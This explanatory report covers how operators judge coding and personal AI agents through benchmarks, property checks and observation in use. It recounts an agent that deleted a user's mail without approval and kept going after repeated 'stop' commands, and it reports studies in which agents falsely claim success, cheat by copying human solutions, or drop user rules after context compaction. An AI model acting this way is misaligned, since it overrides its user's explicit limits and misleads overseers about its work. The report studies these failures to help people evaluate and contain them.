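# Judging whether coding and personal agents are ready for use: benchmarks, property checks and deployed behaviour

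## What is being tested and what has to be decided

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads a request, calls a tool (such as a mailbox search or a terminal command), reads the result and chooses the next step. It often repeats this many times without a person approving each step. A coding agent works on software, while a personal agent works with someone's mail, files, calendar and accounts. Before giving an agent that kind of access, people need some idea of how it will behave. They usually get it from published test scores, their own tests, or using the agent for a while on less important work.

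Summer Yue relied on the last of these. She directs alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent whose website offers to clear an inbox, send emails and manage a calendar (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). It had handled a small "toy" inbox well for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Then she gave it access to her real one. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) copied to his weblog.

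The agent began trashing mail in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while the commands kept running. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. By then, the agent had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive.

### What went wrong, as far as anyone knows

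According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills it. Compaction happens as the limit approaches: the software around the model replaces older messages with a summary, and the model no longer sees whatever the summary leaves out.

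This is her own diagnosis, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. It is consistent with OpenClaw's documentation. The *Compaction* page, which covers a later version than the one she ran, says that automatic compaction is on by default and that older details may drop out of the model's context.

Some details fit this explanation less well. Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and said she had not worked out whether she had missed one. Losing an old instruction also does not obviously explain why the agent kept going after three new ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, the plain word "stop", which is not quite what she typed. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls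 moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it answered that it did and had violated it. Her question restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the model's context while it was deleting.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the incident to test whether the mechanism could work as she described. They gave a mailbox of 460 emails to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025. In nearly her wording, they asked it to suggest deletions and added "don't act until I tell you to". The mailbox came to about 157,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and compaction began at 100,000. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on but never authorised a deletion. The team continued each of 20 compacted sessions with five phrasings of "keep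 going", for a total of 100 continuations.

The agent deleted no mail before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it did so after compaction in 30. It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the scripted user restated the rule just after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one of those 13, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step.

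The failure Yue diagnosed does therefore happen, at least with this model and this mailbox, though it remains unproven that it happened in her own session. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) narrows down the cause further by comparing summaries that kept the user's limits with summaries that dropped them. Agents overstepped in none of the runs with the limits kept, and in 87% of the runs without them. The tests used four domains picked because violations were frequent there, so the 87% figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The difference is still hard to explain unless dropping the limits causes most of the violations.

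### The parts of a test

The software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions, is called the *harness*. In the re-created inbox, compaction is part of the harness, and so would be any button the user has to press before mail is deleted. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, so a score for the model alone leaves out part of the system that deleted Yue's mail.

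A *case* is one test situation, which here consists of the request, the 460 emails and the five tools the agent could call. A *run* is one attempt at a case. Anthropic calls these a "task" and a "trial". Testers repeat cases because model outputs vary, so the same case can go well in one run and badly in the next. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and changes of state.

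A *grader* decides whether a run passed. It can be a program, a model or a person. Wang and colleagues used a program and a model. The program could count deletions by looking for successful calls to the deletion tool. But a summary might keep the rule in different words, so they had another language model read the summary to judge whether the rule was still there.

An agent's closing message is the easiest evidence for a grader to check, but also the least trustworthy. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes evaluation as generally moving in this direction, from the quality of an answer to the state the agent leaves behind.

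Wherever researchers have measured it, agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every altered task complete, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. In one run, the agent submitted a product return, received a confirmation that the researchers had forged, and finished without checking the order's status. The alterations inflate the failure rate, so these figures don't predict how often agents fail at ordinary web tasks, but they do show that a declaration of completion is weak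 evidence of success once something has gone wrong.

The final state doesn't show whether an agent followed a rule like Yue's about asking first. An inbox with ten fewer messages looks the same whether or not its owner approved the deletions, so the grader has to check the trajectory. Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, since agents find valid routes that test designers did not foresee. That is sensible advice for judging whether a task got done, but not for checking whether the agent asked first.

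### Three kinds of evidence

A *benchmark* is a fixed, shared set of cases with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives coding agents reported problems from public software projects, and a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Because every agent gets the same cases, the scores can be used to compare how capable the agents are. They are not meant to show whether a particular harness drops a particular user's rule.

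A *property* is a statement that should be true of every run of a given kind, whatever the task, such as "Nothing is deleted without approval." A *property check*, such as the inbox experiment, determines whether the property held in a particular run. A set of these checks shows only whether the agent broke the rule in the runs tested, and someone has to write the rule precisely enough for a grader to apply. But operators can choose which rule to test, and even a few cases can reveal a violation.

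*Observation in deployment* means watching the agent on real work, through logs, monitoring and complaints. It shows what happens in the operator's own use, which is what an operator most wants to know. Anthropic lists three drawbacks: problems reach users before anyone knows of them, the signals can be noisy, and there is often no established right answer to grade against. Yue's case is an example of the first, since she learned of her agent's failure when it harmed her.

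She had weeks of the third kind of evidence, from real use of the product, but no session long enough to trigger compaction. In the experiment, the agent obeyed its instruction in every session before compaction, while it could still see the instruction. If it always does so, more weeks with a small inbox would have shown no failures. One test with a large mailbox might have, which is why the choice of situations (testers call this coverage) can matter more than the amount of testing.

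### The operator's decision

The *operator* is the person or organisation that decides what an agent may do and answers for the result. Yue was the operator of her own agent, and a company is the operator of its coding agents. The definition includes answering for the result because that responsibility is easy to overlook. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, complained of "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm and leave the matter there.

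An operator has to decide whether this version of the agent, with these permissions, may do this work, given how often it is likely to fail and how bad the failures would be. If any part of this changes, the earlier evidence may no longer apply. The question "Is this agent safe?" leaves out these details and is too loose for an operator to settle.

The version includes the harness, including details few users see. Wang and colleagues had the same model summarise the same tool-using sessions under two different summarising prompts. The user's rule survived 18.5% of the time with one prompt and 36.3% with the other. They then added a small second model that picked out the user's standing rules and attached them to every summary, which raised retention above 90% in all three test settings. Neither change altered the main model, so recording only the model's name doesn't identify which agent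 passed.

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. In the experiment, and apparently in Yue's setup, the rule requiring approval existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and the deletion tool worked with or without it. If the harness had refused deletions until the user confirmed them, Yue would only have been annoyed when the agent forgot the rule. The task matters too, because a toy inbox and a real one can require the same permissions but differ in ways that affect whether the agent follows the rule.

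The operator still has to decide what rate and severity of failure to accept. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in one run out of a hundred, independently each time. With one run every working day, or 250 a year, the operator should expect two or three violations a year, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. That may be acceptable if each violation is a badly named file, but probably not if it is a payment to the wrong person.

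### Why coding agents are easier to forgive

How serious a mistake is depends largely on whether someone can notice and reverse it. Both are easier with coding agents. Software projects come with tests, which are programs that check whether other programs behave as they should, and Anthropic says this makes software generally straightforward to evaluate. Most projects also use version control, which stores earlier states of the code. If an agent damages its own copy of the code, a programmer can discard that copy.

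A personal agent has neither of these by default. No test suite can determine which of several hundred emails their owner will want next year. A sent message is in someone else's inbox, and a payment may be impossible to reverse. Yue's case could have been worse, since people can usually recover mail from the trash for a while.

The advantage has limits. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the request for changes it was supposed to update tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy. Coding agents also lose instructions. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and no summarising method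 they tried kept more than 28.6% of them. Finally, some things a coding agent can reach, such as a live database, are usually not protected by version control.

An agent's permissions are therefore a better guide to how much evidence an operator should want than the label "coding" or "personal", which is only a rough guide. A coding agent with write access to a live customer database poses much the same problem as a personal agent with a bank login. A personal agent that can only draft messages for its owner to send is about as easy to correct as a coding agent working on a spare copy. An unsure operator can start by allowing only drafts and widen the access as evidence from each step comes in.

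## What a benchmark score says about an agent in use

Developers announce most new models with benchmark scores, so a score is often the first evidence an operator sees about a coding agent. SWE-bench Verified became the standard benchmark after OpenAI published it in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, but by then several groups of researchers had examined it in detail, so it is a good example of what goes into a score.

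### How SWE-bench Verified makes a score

The benchmark consists of 500 past changes to twelve public Python projects. Each change began with an *issue*, a written report of a problem. Someone then fixed the problem in a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can review and merge into the main code.

The agent receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a set of added and removed lines. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent never sees the tests that decide the result. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. The rest passed both times and are used to check whether the patch breaks existing behaviour. The agent resolves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of the 500 problems it resolves.

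Most of these problems are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the engineers who screened the problems expected 39% of them to take under 15 minutes and another 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour. Those estimates may be low. When METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers try four of the "under 15 minutes" problems, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half of the 500 problems come from a single project, the web framework Django, so Django counts for almost as much of the final score as the other eleven projects together.

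### What the average leaves out

Each run counts only as a pass or a fail. Suppose two agents each resolve 400 of the 500 problems. When they fail, one just writes a patch that doesn't work, while the other sometimes also deletes a file that the rest of the program needs. An operator would much rather have the first agent, but both score 80%.

The score also leaves out how an agent arrived at a passing patch. In August 2025, METR reviewed agents' work on real software tasks for its *Research Update* and found several runs in which the agent had looked up the human programmer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs because its staff had checked for cheating, but a grader that only ran the tests would presumably have counted them as successes.

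An agent can also pass SWE-bench Verified despite damaging something elsewhere, because the benchmark runs only the tests in the test files that the original pull request changed, according to Brand and Denain. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed. It found that 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix, according to the summary by Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. A problem can have more than one good solution, so the 29.6% is not an error rate.

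The harness also affects the score, sometimes heavily. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that all use the model Claude Opus 4.6 but run it in different harnesses. Their scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%. The lowest is for Claude Code, made by the model's developer, Anthropic. Other companies may have tuned their harnesses to the benchmark, so this doesn't show that Claude Code is a bad choice for other work. But an operator can't expect a model to match its score in a different harness.

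### Whether a maintainer would merge the result

Many software projects require more of code than passing the tests. METR's August 2025 review compared test results with whether the code was ready to merge, using 18 tasks from two large public projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

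Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work, so they were still a useful head start. The sample is very small, the reviewers did not maintain the projects, and both projects have strict standards.

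*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger METR study by Parker Whitfill and three colleagues. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

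Maintainers' judgements vary, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Adjusted acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

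The test score counts all of the rejected patches as passes. Some were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, which matters far more to an operator.

Each agent in METR's study had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The gap seemed to be growing, but the evidence for this weakened when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The 24-point gap depends on the standards of three projects and on models that newer ones have replaced, so an operator can't correct a current score by subtracting 24 points.

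### Pull requests on GitHub

How often GitHub maintainers accept agents' pull requests seems like a direct check on benchmark scores. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports acceptance rates of 35–64% for 7,122 pull requests to popular projects, meaning those with at least 500 stars from GitHub users. These were part of a larger set of 456,535 pull requests from five agents. Gorinova and colleagues cite the acceptance rates as if they covered the whole set, and contrast them with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

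Their full table, which differs slightly from the range they give in the text, also includes rejections. The two kinds of outcome don't add up to 100%. If the remaining pull requests were still waiting for a decision, the rates look like this:

| Who wrote the pull request | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided | Accepted, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
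| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

Leaving out the undecided pull requests raises every acceptance rate and moves Copilot from last place to just ahead of Devin. The agents still have lower rates than people, but people didn't have all of their pull requests accepted either, so comparing an agent's rate with 100% exaggerates its shortfall.

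These rates also differ from benchmark scores in more basic ways, so the two shouldn't be compared. Every agent gets the same 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, while on GitHub people choose which jobs to give each agent. Projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 76.5% of those written by people, so an agent that gets more documentation work may look better overall. Agents on GitHub can also use a reviewer's comments to make a second attempt.

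Pull requests are sometimes rejected for reasons other than faulty code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the most common reasons included reviewers abandoning the pull request and somebody else having submitted the same change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites another study, in which researchers inspected 717 closed agent pull requests and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

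Acceptance isn't proof of quality either. In Li and colleagues' sample, 58.2% of agents' pull requests received no explicit review, and half of Codex's accepted ones closed within 18 minutes. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor guide to the code's later quality. An acceptance rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of correct changes, so the gap between acceptance rates of 35–64% and a benchmark score of 70% doesn't measure how far the benchmark overstates agents' performance.

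The 2025 rates are also out of date. Codex had been available for only five weeks when Li and colleagues stopped collecting data in June 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later edition of the dataset, which had 932,791 pull requests by 1 August, about twice as many. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the probability of a merge at 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, after adjusting for project and period. The samples differ, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of improvement, but the older range is too dated to use for planning.

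Measuring how long merged code lasts might be a better test, but the results so far conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that readers can't yet tell whether the studies disagree about the agents or only about how to measure them.

### When the tests are wrong

METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found the opposite fault, with tests rejecting correct patches. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

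The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details a correct solution didn't need. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned, so a correct fix could fail because its function had a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the issue didn't describe. One original pull request had fixed three bugs, but the agent received a description of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

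OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. Still, the faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If none of them can be solved from the description alone, a flawless agent would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

Models do solve some of these problems, apparently because they have seen the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the issue, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had such a parameter. Every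 leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Such memory raises a model's score but doesn't help an operator whose code is private.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Experienced engineers judged 34.1% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision separately judged 27.4% to be broken. OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. Some tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers reported the second problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

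The best pass rate on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, then at least 10% of all the tasks are broken ones that it passed anyway. Weak tests, lucky guesses and some contamination could all have contributed. Overly strict tests lower a score and weak tests raise it, so an operator can't tell from the total whether it is too high or too low.

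### What the score is supposed to measure

Even with perfect tests, someone has to decide what passing them is evidence of. A *construct* is a quality that researchers can't measure directly, such as "coding capability". A benchmark has *construct validity* if there is good evidence that its scores measure the construct they are supposed to.

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, distinguish several kinds of evidence, including *content validity* (the tasks cover the different parts of the ability) and *discriminant validity* (the score is distinct from measures of other things). Gorinova and colleagues argue that a benchmark lacks discriminant validity when it reports a model's ability but can't separate the model from the harness. Predictive validity is a separate question of whether scores forecast later behaviour.

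Berndt and colleagues examined nine benchmarks from the launch reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models at the time. Only two, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, appear in all three reports. SWE-bench Pro still appears in the Claude Opus 5.5 report. The team excluded one benchmark because its makers had published too little about it. Of the other eight, only two come with an explicit statement of the ability they measure. Seven use a pass rate, and for five of them it is the only main measure.

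A pass rate on patches may be good evidence that an agent can write code to a given description. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can do other parts of software engineering, such as working out what a client needs, designing a system or reviewing somebody else's code. The study is preliminary, and one researcher inferred most of the labels from the tasks. The team also didn't check whether the benchmarks' makers had gathered evidence of validity elsewhere. The findings justify caution about broad claims, but they don't show that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

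Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure more of what METR's maintainers cared about. FrontierCode has 150 tasks written by projects' own maintainers and is meant to test whether a human reviewer would merge the code. It combines tests with a language model that grades, for example, whether a patch stays within its task and follows the project's conventions. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. This looks like an improvement, provided the model's grades match real maintainers' judgments, which researchers would have to check separately.

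### Comparing a benchmark with the work

An operator can investigate part of content validity without waiting for researchers, by comparing a benchmark's tasks with the work the agent will do. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, propose a way to do this for code. They take the reference solution to each task, usually the original human patch, and describe it on three axes:

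- **Spread** is how widely the change is distributed. One indicator is the share of the project's directories that the change reaches. Another is how evenly the changed lines fall across files, H = −(1/log₂ n) Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where n is the number of files and pₖ is the share of changed lines in file k. With 100 changed lines in two files, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 and a 50/50 split gives 1. A change to a single file gets 0.
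- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by all added and removed lines. New code alone scores 1, and replacing 20 lines with 20 others scores 0.5.
- **Centrality** is how important the affected code is to the rest of the project. It combines how many modules depend on that code, how many it depends on, how often recent changes touched the same files, and how large and complex the affected functions are.

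The team applied this to 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes, even when both were described as testing the same kind of work. Three of the five test "feature implementation", but FEA-Bench uses changes that add new components, FeatBench uses changes within existing functions, and FeatureBench removes working code and has the agent restore it. A company that mostly modifies existing software would learn more from FeatBench than from the other two.

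Across 14,922 runs with six combinations of model and harness, the tasks agents resolved tended to have lower spread and centrality than the ones they didn't. Benchmarks full of small, isolated fixes may therefore overstate how well an agent will do on widely shared code. But the association was modest, and the analysis didn't separate it from other differences between the benchmarks, so nobody can use the profile to predict an agent's success rate.

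A company that wants an agent to maintain its billing software could follow Shayanfar and colleagues' procedure. It would first collect finished changes of the kind it plans to delegate, along with the original requests, the earlier code, the accepted patches and any tests. It should record which changes had no tests, because quietly dropping them could make the collection easier than the real work. It would then calculate the same indicators for its own changes and for several benchmarks. If its changes usually touch code that many other modules depend on, and a benchmark's rarely do, the company needs another benchmark or some test tasks of its own.

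The company should also compare the information the agent is given in the benchmark with what it will be given in use. FEA-Bench supplies the names and descriptions of the functions to write, so a good score there doesn't show that an agent can work from a one-line request. The company should then test the complete agent with the same model, harness, instructions and limits it intends to use. Before the company changes how it works, someone should read the agent's patches that are much larger or smaller than the human-written ones.

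Shayanfar and colleagues have not yet tested whether this procedure leads companies to better decisions. All five benchmarks use Python. The profile also leaves out vague requirements and specialist knowledge, and in billing software these could matter more than the number of directories a change reaches.

### What an operator can conclude

Benchmarks are still the easiest way to compare coding agents. Once the tests exist, they can score a new agent on all 500 problems without a human reviewer, and anyone with the same setup can repeat the comparison, although an agent's results vary somewhat between runs. A fixed set of tests at least applies the same standard to every agent, which human reviewers may not do. The maintainers in METR's study had to read every patch, and they still rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

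Scores are also good for following broad trends. Faulty tasks and contamination make the last few points hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise on SWE-bench Pro from 23.3% to 80.3%. In METR's study, maintainers' acceptance rates rose along with the test scores, though perhaps more slowly.

A low score is often more informative than a high one to an operator choosing an agent. The faults that OpenAI identified might lower an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 16 points, so they can't explain a score of 30%. An agent that fails most well-described, fairly small fixes in well-known projects is a poor candidate for vaguer work on unfamiliar code. The operator still needs to check the harness before ruling out the model. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's setup, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different harness.

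In June 2025, before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain thought that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. They estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid. Given the audit's findings, it is safer to conclude only that a high-scoring agent can probably handle many such problems in well-known projects when it runs in the same harness as in the benchmark. A lead of two or three points over an agent in another harness is too small to decide which one to use.

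A score of 80% doesn't mean that an agent will resolve 80% of a company's own issues, or that the company's reviewers will accept 80% of the patches. The score also doesn't show how much damage the other 20% might do. A coding score is even less informative about a personal agent, since none of the 500 problems involves a user who asks the agent to wait for approval.

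## Writing properties and checking them on a few cases

To check whether an agent waits for approval, an operator can write that rule as a property and test it directly. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, which also shows what a few handwritten cases miss.

### Property-based testing in software

Programmers usually test a function with examples, such as checking that a sorting function turns [1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. But a programmer who overlooked an unusual input when writing the function will probably overlook it again when writing the tests, as Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*.

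In *property-based testing*, the programmer writes a *property*, a statement that should be true for every input. For a sorting function, this might be "the output is in order and contains the same items as the input". The programmer also supplies a *generator*, which produces many suitable random inputs. A tool then runs the function on these inputs and checks whether any of them breaks the property. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell.

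*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function with a mistake in it. The function takes the first item in the list and puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, but drops any other item equal to it. It sorts [3, 1, 2] correctly. But a generator of random lists will soon produce one with a duplicate, such as [7, −2, 4, 7, 0], and the function returns [−2, 0, 4, 7], which is missing a 7. Modern tools then *shrink* the failing input by trying simpler versions until they reach a minimal one that still fails. Here that could be [0, 0], which makes the problem with duplicates obvious.

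The wrong output is still in order, so a test that checked only the order would pass it. It would even pass a function that always returned an empty list. Rules for agents can have the same weakness.

### What carries over to agents

For property checks on agents, someone usually picks perhaps ten or thirty cases by hand instead of generating them with a program, then runs the agent on each and checks whether the property held. A program can instantly generate random lists of numbers to test a sorting function, but testing an email agent requires a believable mailbox, a request and a user who replies. Each agent run also takes much longer than sorting a list.

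Shrinking a case is also harder, because an agent might pass the simpler version by luck. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) compare this to "flaky" software tests, which can pass once and fail the next time even though the software hasn't changed.

If the grader is right, a single violation proves that the agent can break the rule, but a result with no violations is weak evidence of how often it does. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, quote the old saying that testing "can only show the presence of errors, not their absence". An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, independently each time, has a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without a violation.

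That applies to random testing as well, but a generator at least gives testers a defined population of inputs to sample from, which ten hand-picked cases do not. But people can choose situations that random inputs would rarely produce, such as a mailbox just large enough to trigger compaction. Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs that generic random inputs almost never expose, so testers who use a generator still have to direct it towards the inputs that matter.

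In much of the research on agents and property-based testing, agents write the tests and ordinary software is tested. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent test 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, and 56% of the 50 they reviewed were valid. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, extended the approach to programs such as databases and compilers, whose maintainers have confirmed 65 of the reported bugs. These results show how well agents find bugs, which is a coding skill, but not whether an agent will follow its operator's rules.

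In one of the mistaken reports from that research, the agent tested a function that calculates the date of Easter, using the property that Easter falls on a Sunday. The function broke this property in some years under the Julian calendar, but its maintainers replied that they had intended this. The test worked, but it checked for the wrong property. An operator's rules can be wrong in the same way, and only someone who knows what the agent is for can tell.

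### Four forms of property

Most rules for agents take one of four forms. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) treats a trajectory as a numbered list of tool calls, each with its arguments and result, and states rules about it in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". For rules about approval, the list must also include the user's messages.

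| Form | Example | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never delete the backup folder | G ¬delete(backup) |
| Obligation | Close every file you open | For every file f: G(open(f) → F close(f)) |
| Ordering | Get approval before deleting a message | For every message m deleted at step i, there is a step j < i at which the user approves deleting m |
| Invariance | Treat two wordings of the same request alike | If requests x and y are equivalent, outcome(x) = outcome(y) |

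The letters f and m make both halves of a rule refer to the same thing. Without them, approval to delete one message would count as approval to delete any message. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses letters in the same way for a rule that an agent must open a file before reading it.

A program can detect a violation of a prohibition or ordering rule at the step where it happens. It can also check a proposed action before the agent carries it out, so the harness can use the same rule to block the action. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked actions that broke a rule and warned the agent, compliance improved for five of the seven models they tested. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven models because the agent had no chance to recover.

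A tester cannot tell that an agent has broken an obligation until the run ends, because the agent might still meet it at the next step, for example by closing a file it had left open. The check therefore needs the complete trajectory, and the tester has to decide what counts as the end. For an assistant that is always on, this could be the end of the task or a fixed deadline.

An invariance property compares two or more runs, so no single trajectory can violate it. Software testers call this kind of relation *metamorphic*. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), and a tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. This is useful for personal agents because often nobody has decided in advance which emails the agent should select. "Delete the March newsletters" and "get rid of the newsletters from March" should still lead to the same deletions.

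Because runs vary, the tester has to run each wording several times and compare how often each outcome occurs. The tester also has to decide which differences matter. A change in the wording of the agent's reply probably doesn't matter, but a change in which messages it deletes does.

### Why prohibitions are not enough

An agent that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. It also satisfies the rule about approval, since it never deletes anything, and the rule about closing files, since it never opens any. A useless agent would pass a set of rules like these, just as an empty list passes a test that checks only the order, so operators also need to check that the agent did its job.

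Prohibitions can miss serious failures by agents that carry out tasks, because an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add a "Remember me" option to Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. The agent made logins last longer and stopped after the functional tests passed. It did nothing forbidden, but it never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old session cookie could still work after it should have expired.

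Feng and colleagues measured how common this is on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents' code works and whether it is secure. They looked only at runs whose code worked. With GLM-5.3, 80.77% of these runs failed the safety tests. A forbidden action contributed to the failure in 30.00% of all the working runs and an unfulfilled obligation in 56.92%, with some runs having both. If every unsafe run had at least one of the two, about 51% of the working runs were unsafe without any forbidden action, so even a perfect check for forbidden actions would have missed them.

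A language model assigned these labels, and the line between the two categories depends partly on how the rule is worded. The Rdiffweb failure would count as a breach of a prohibition if the rule were "Do not leave expired sessions usable" and covered the finished software, not only the agent's actions. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the omissions are failures under either label.

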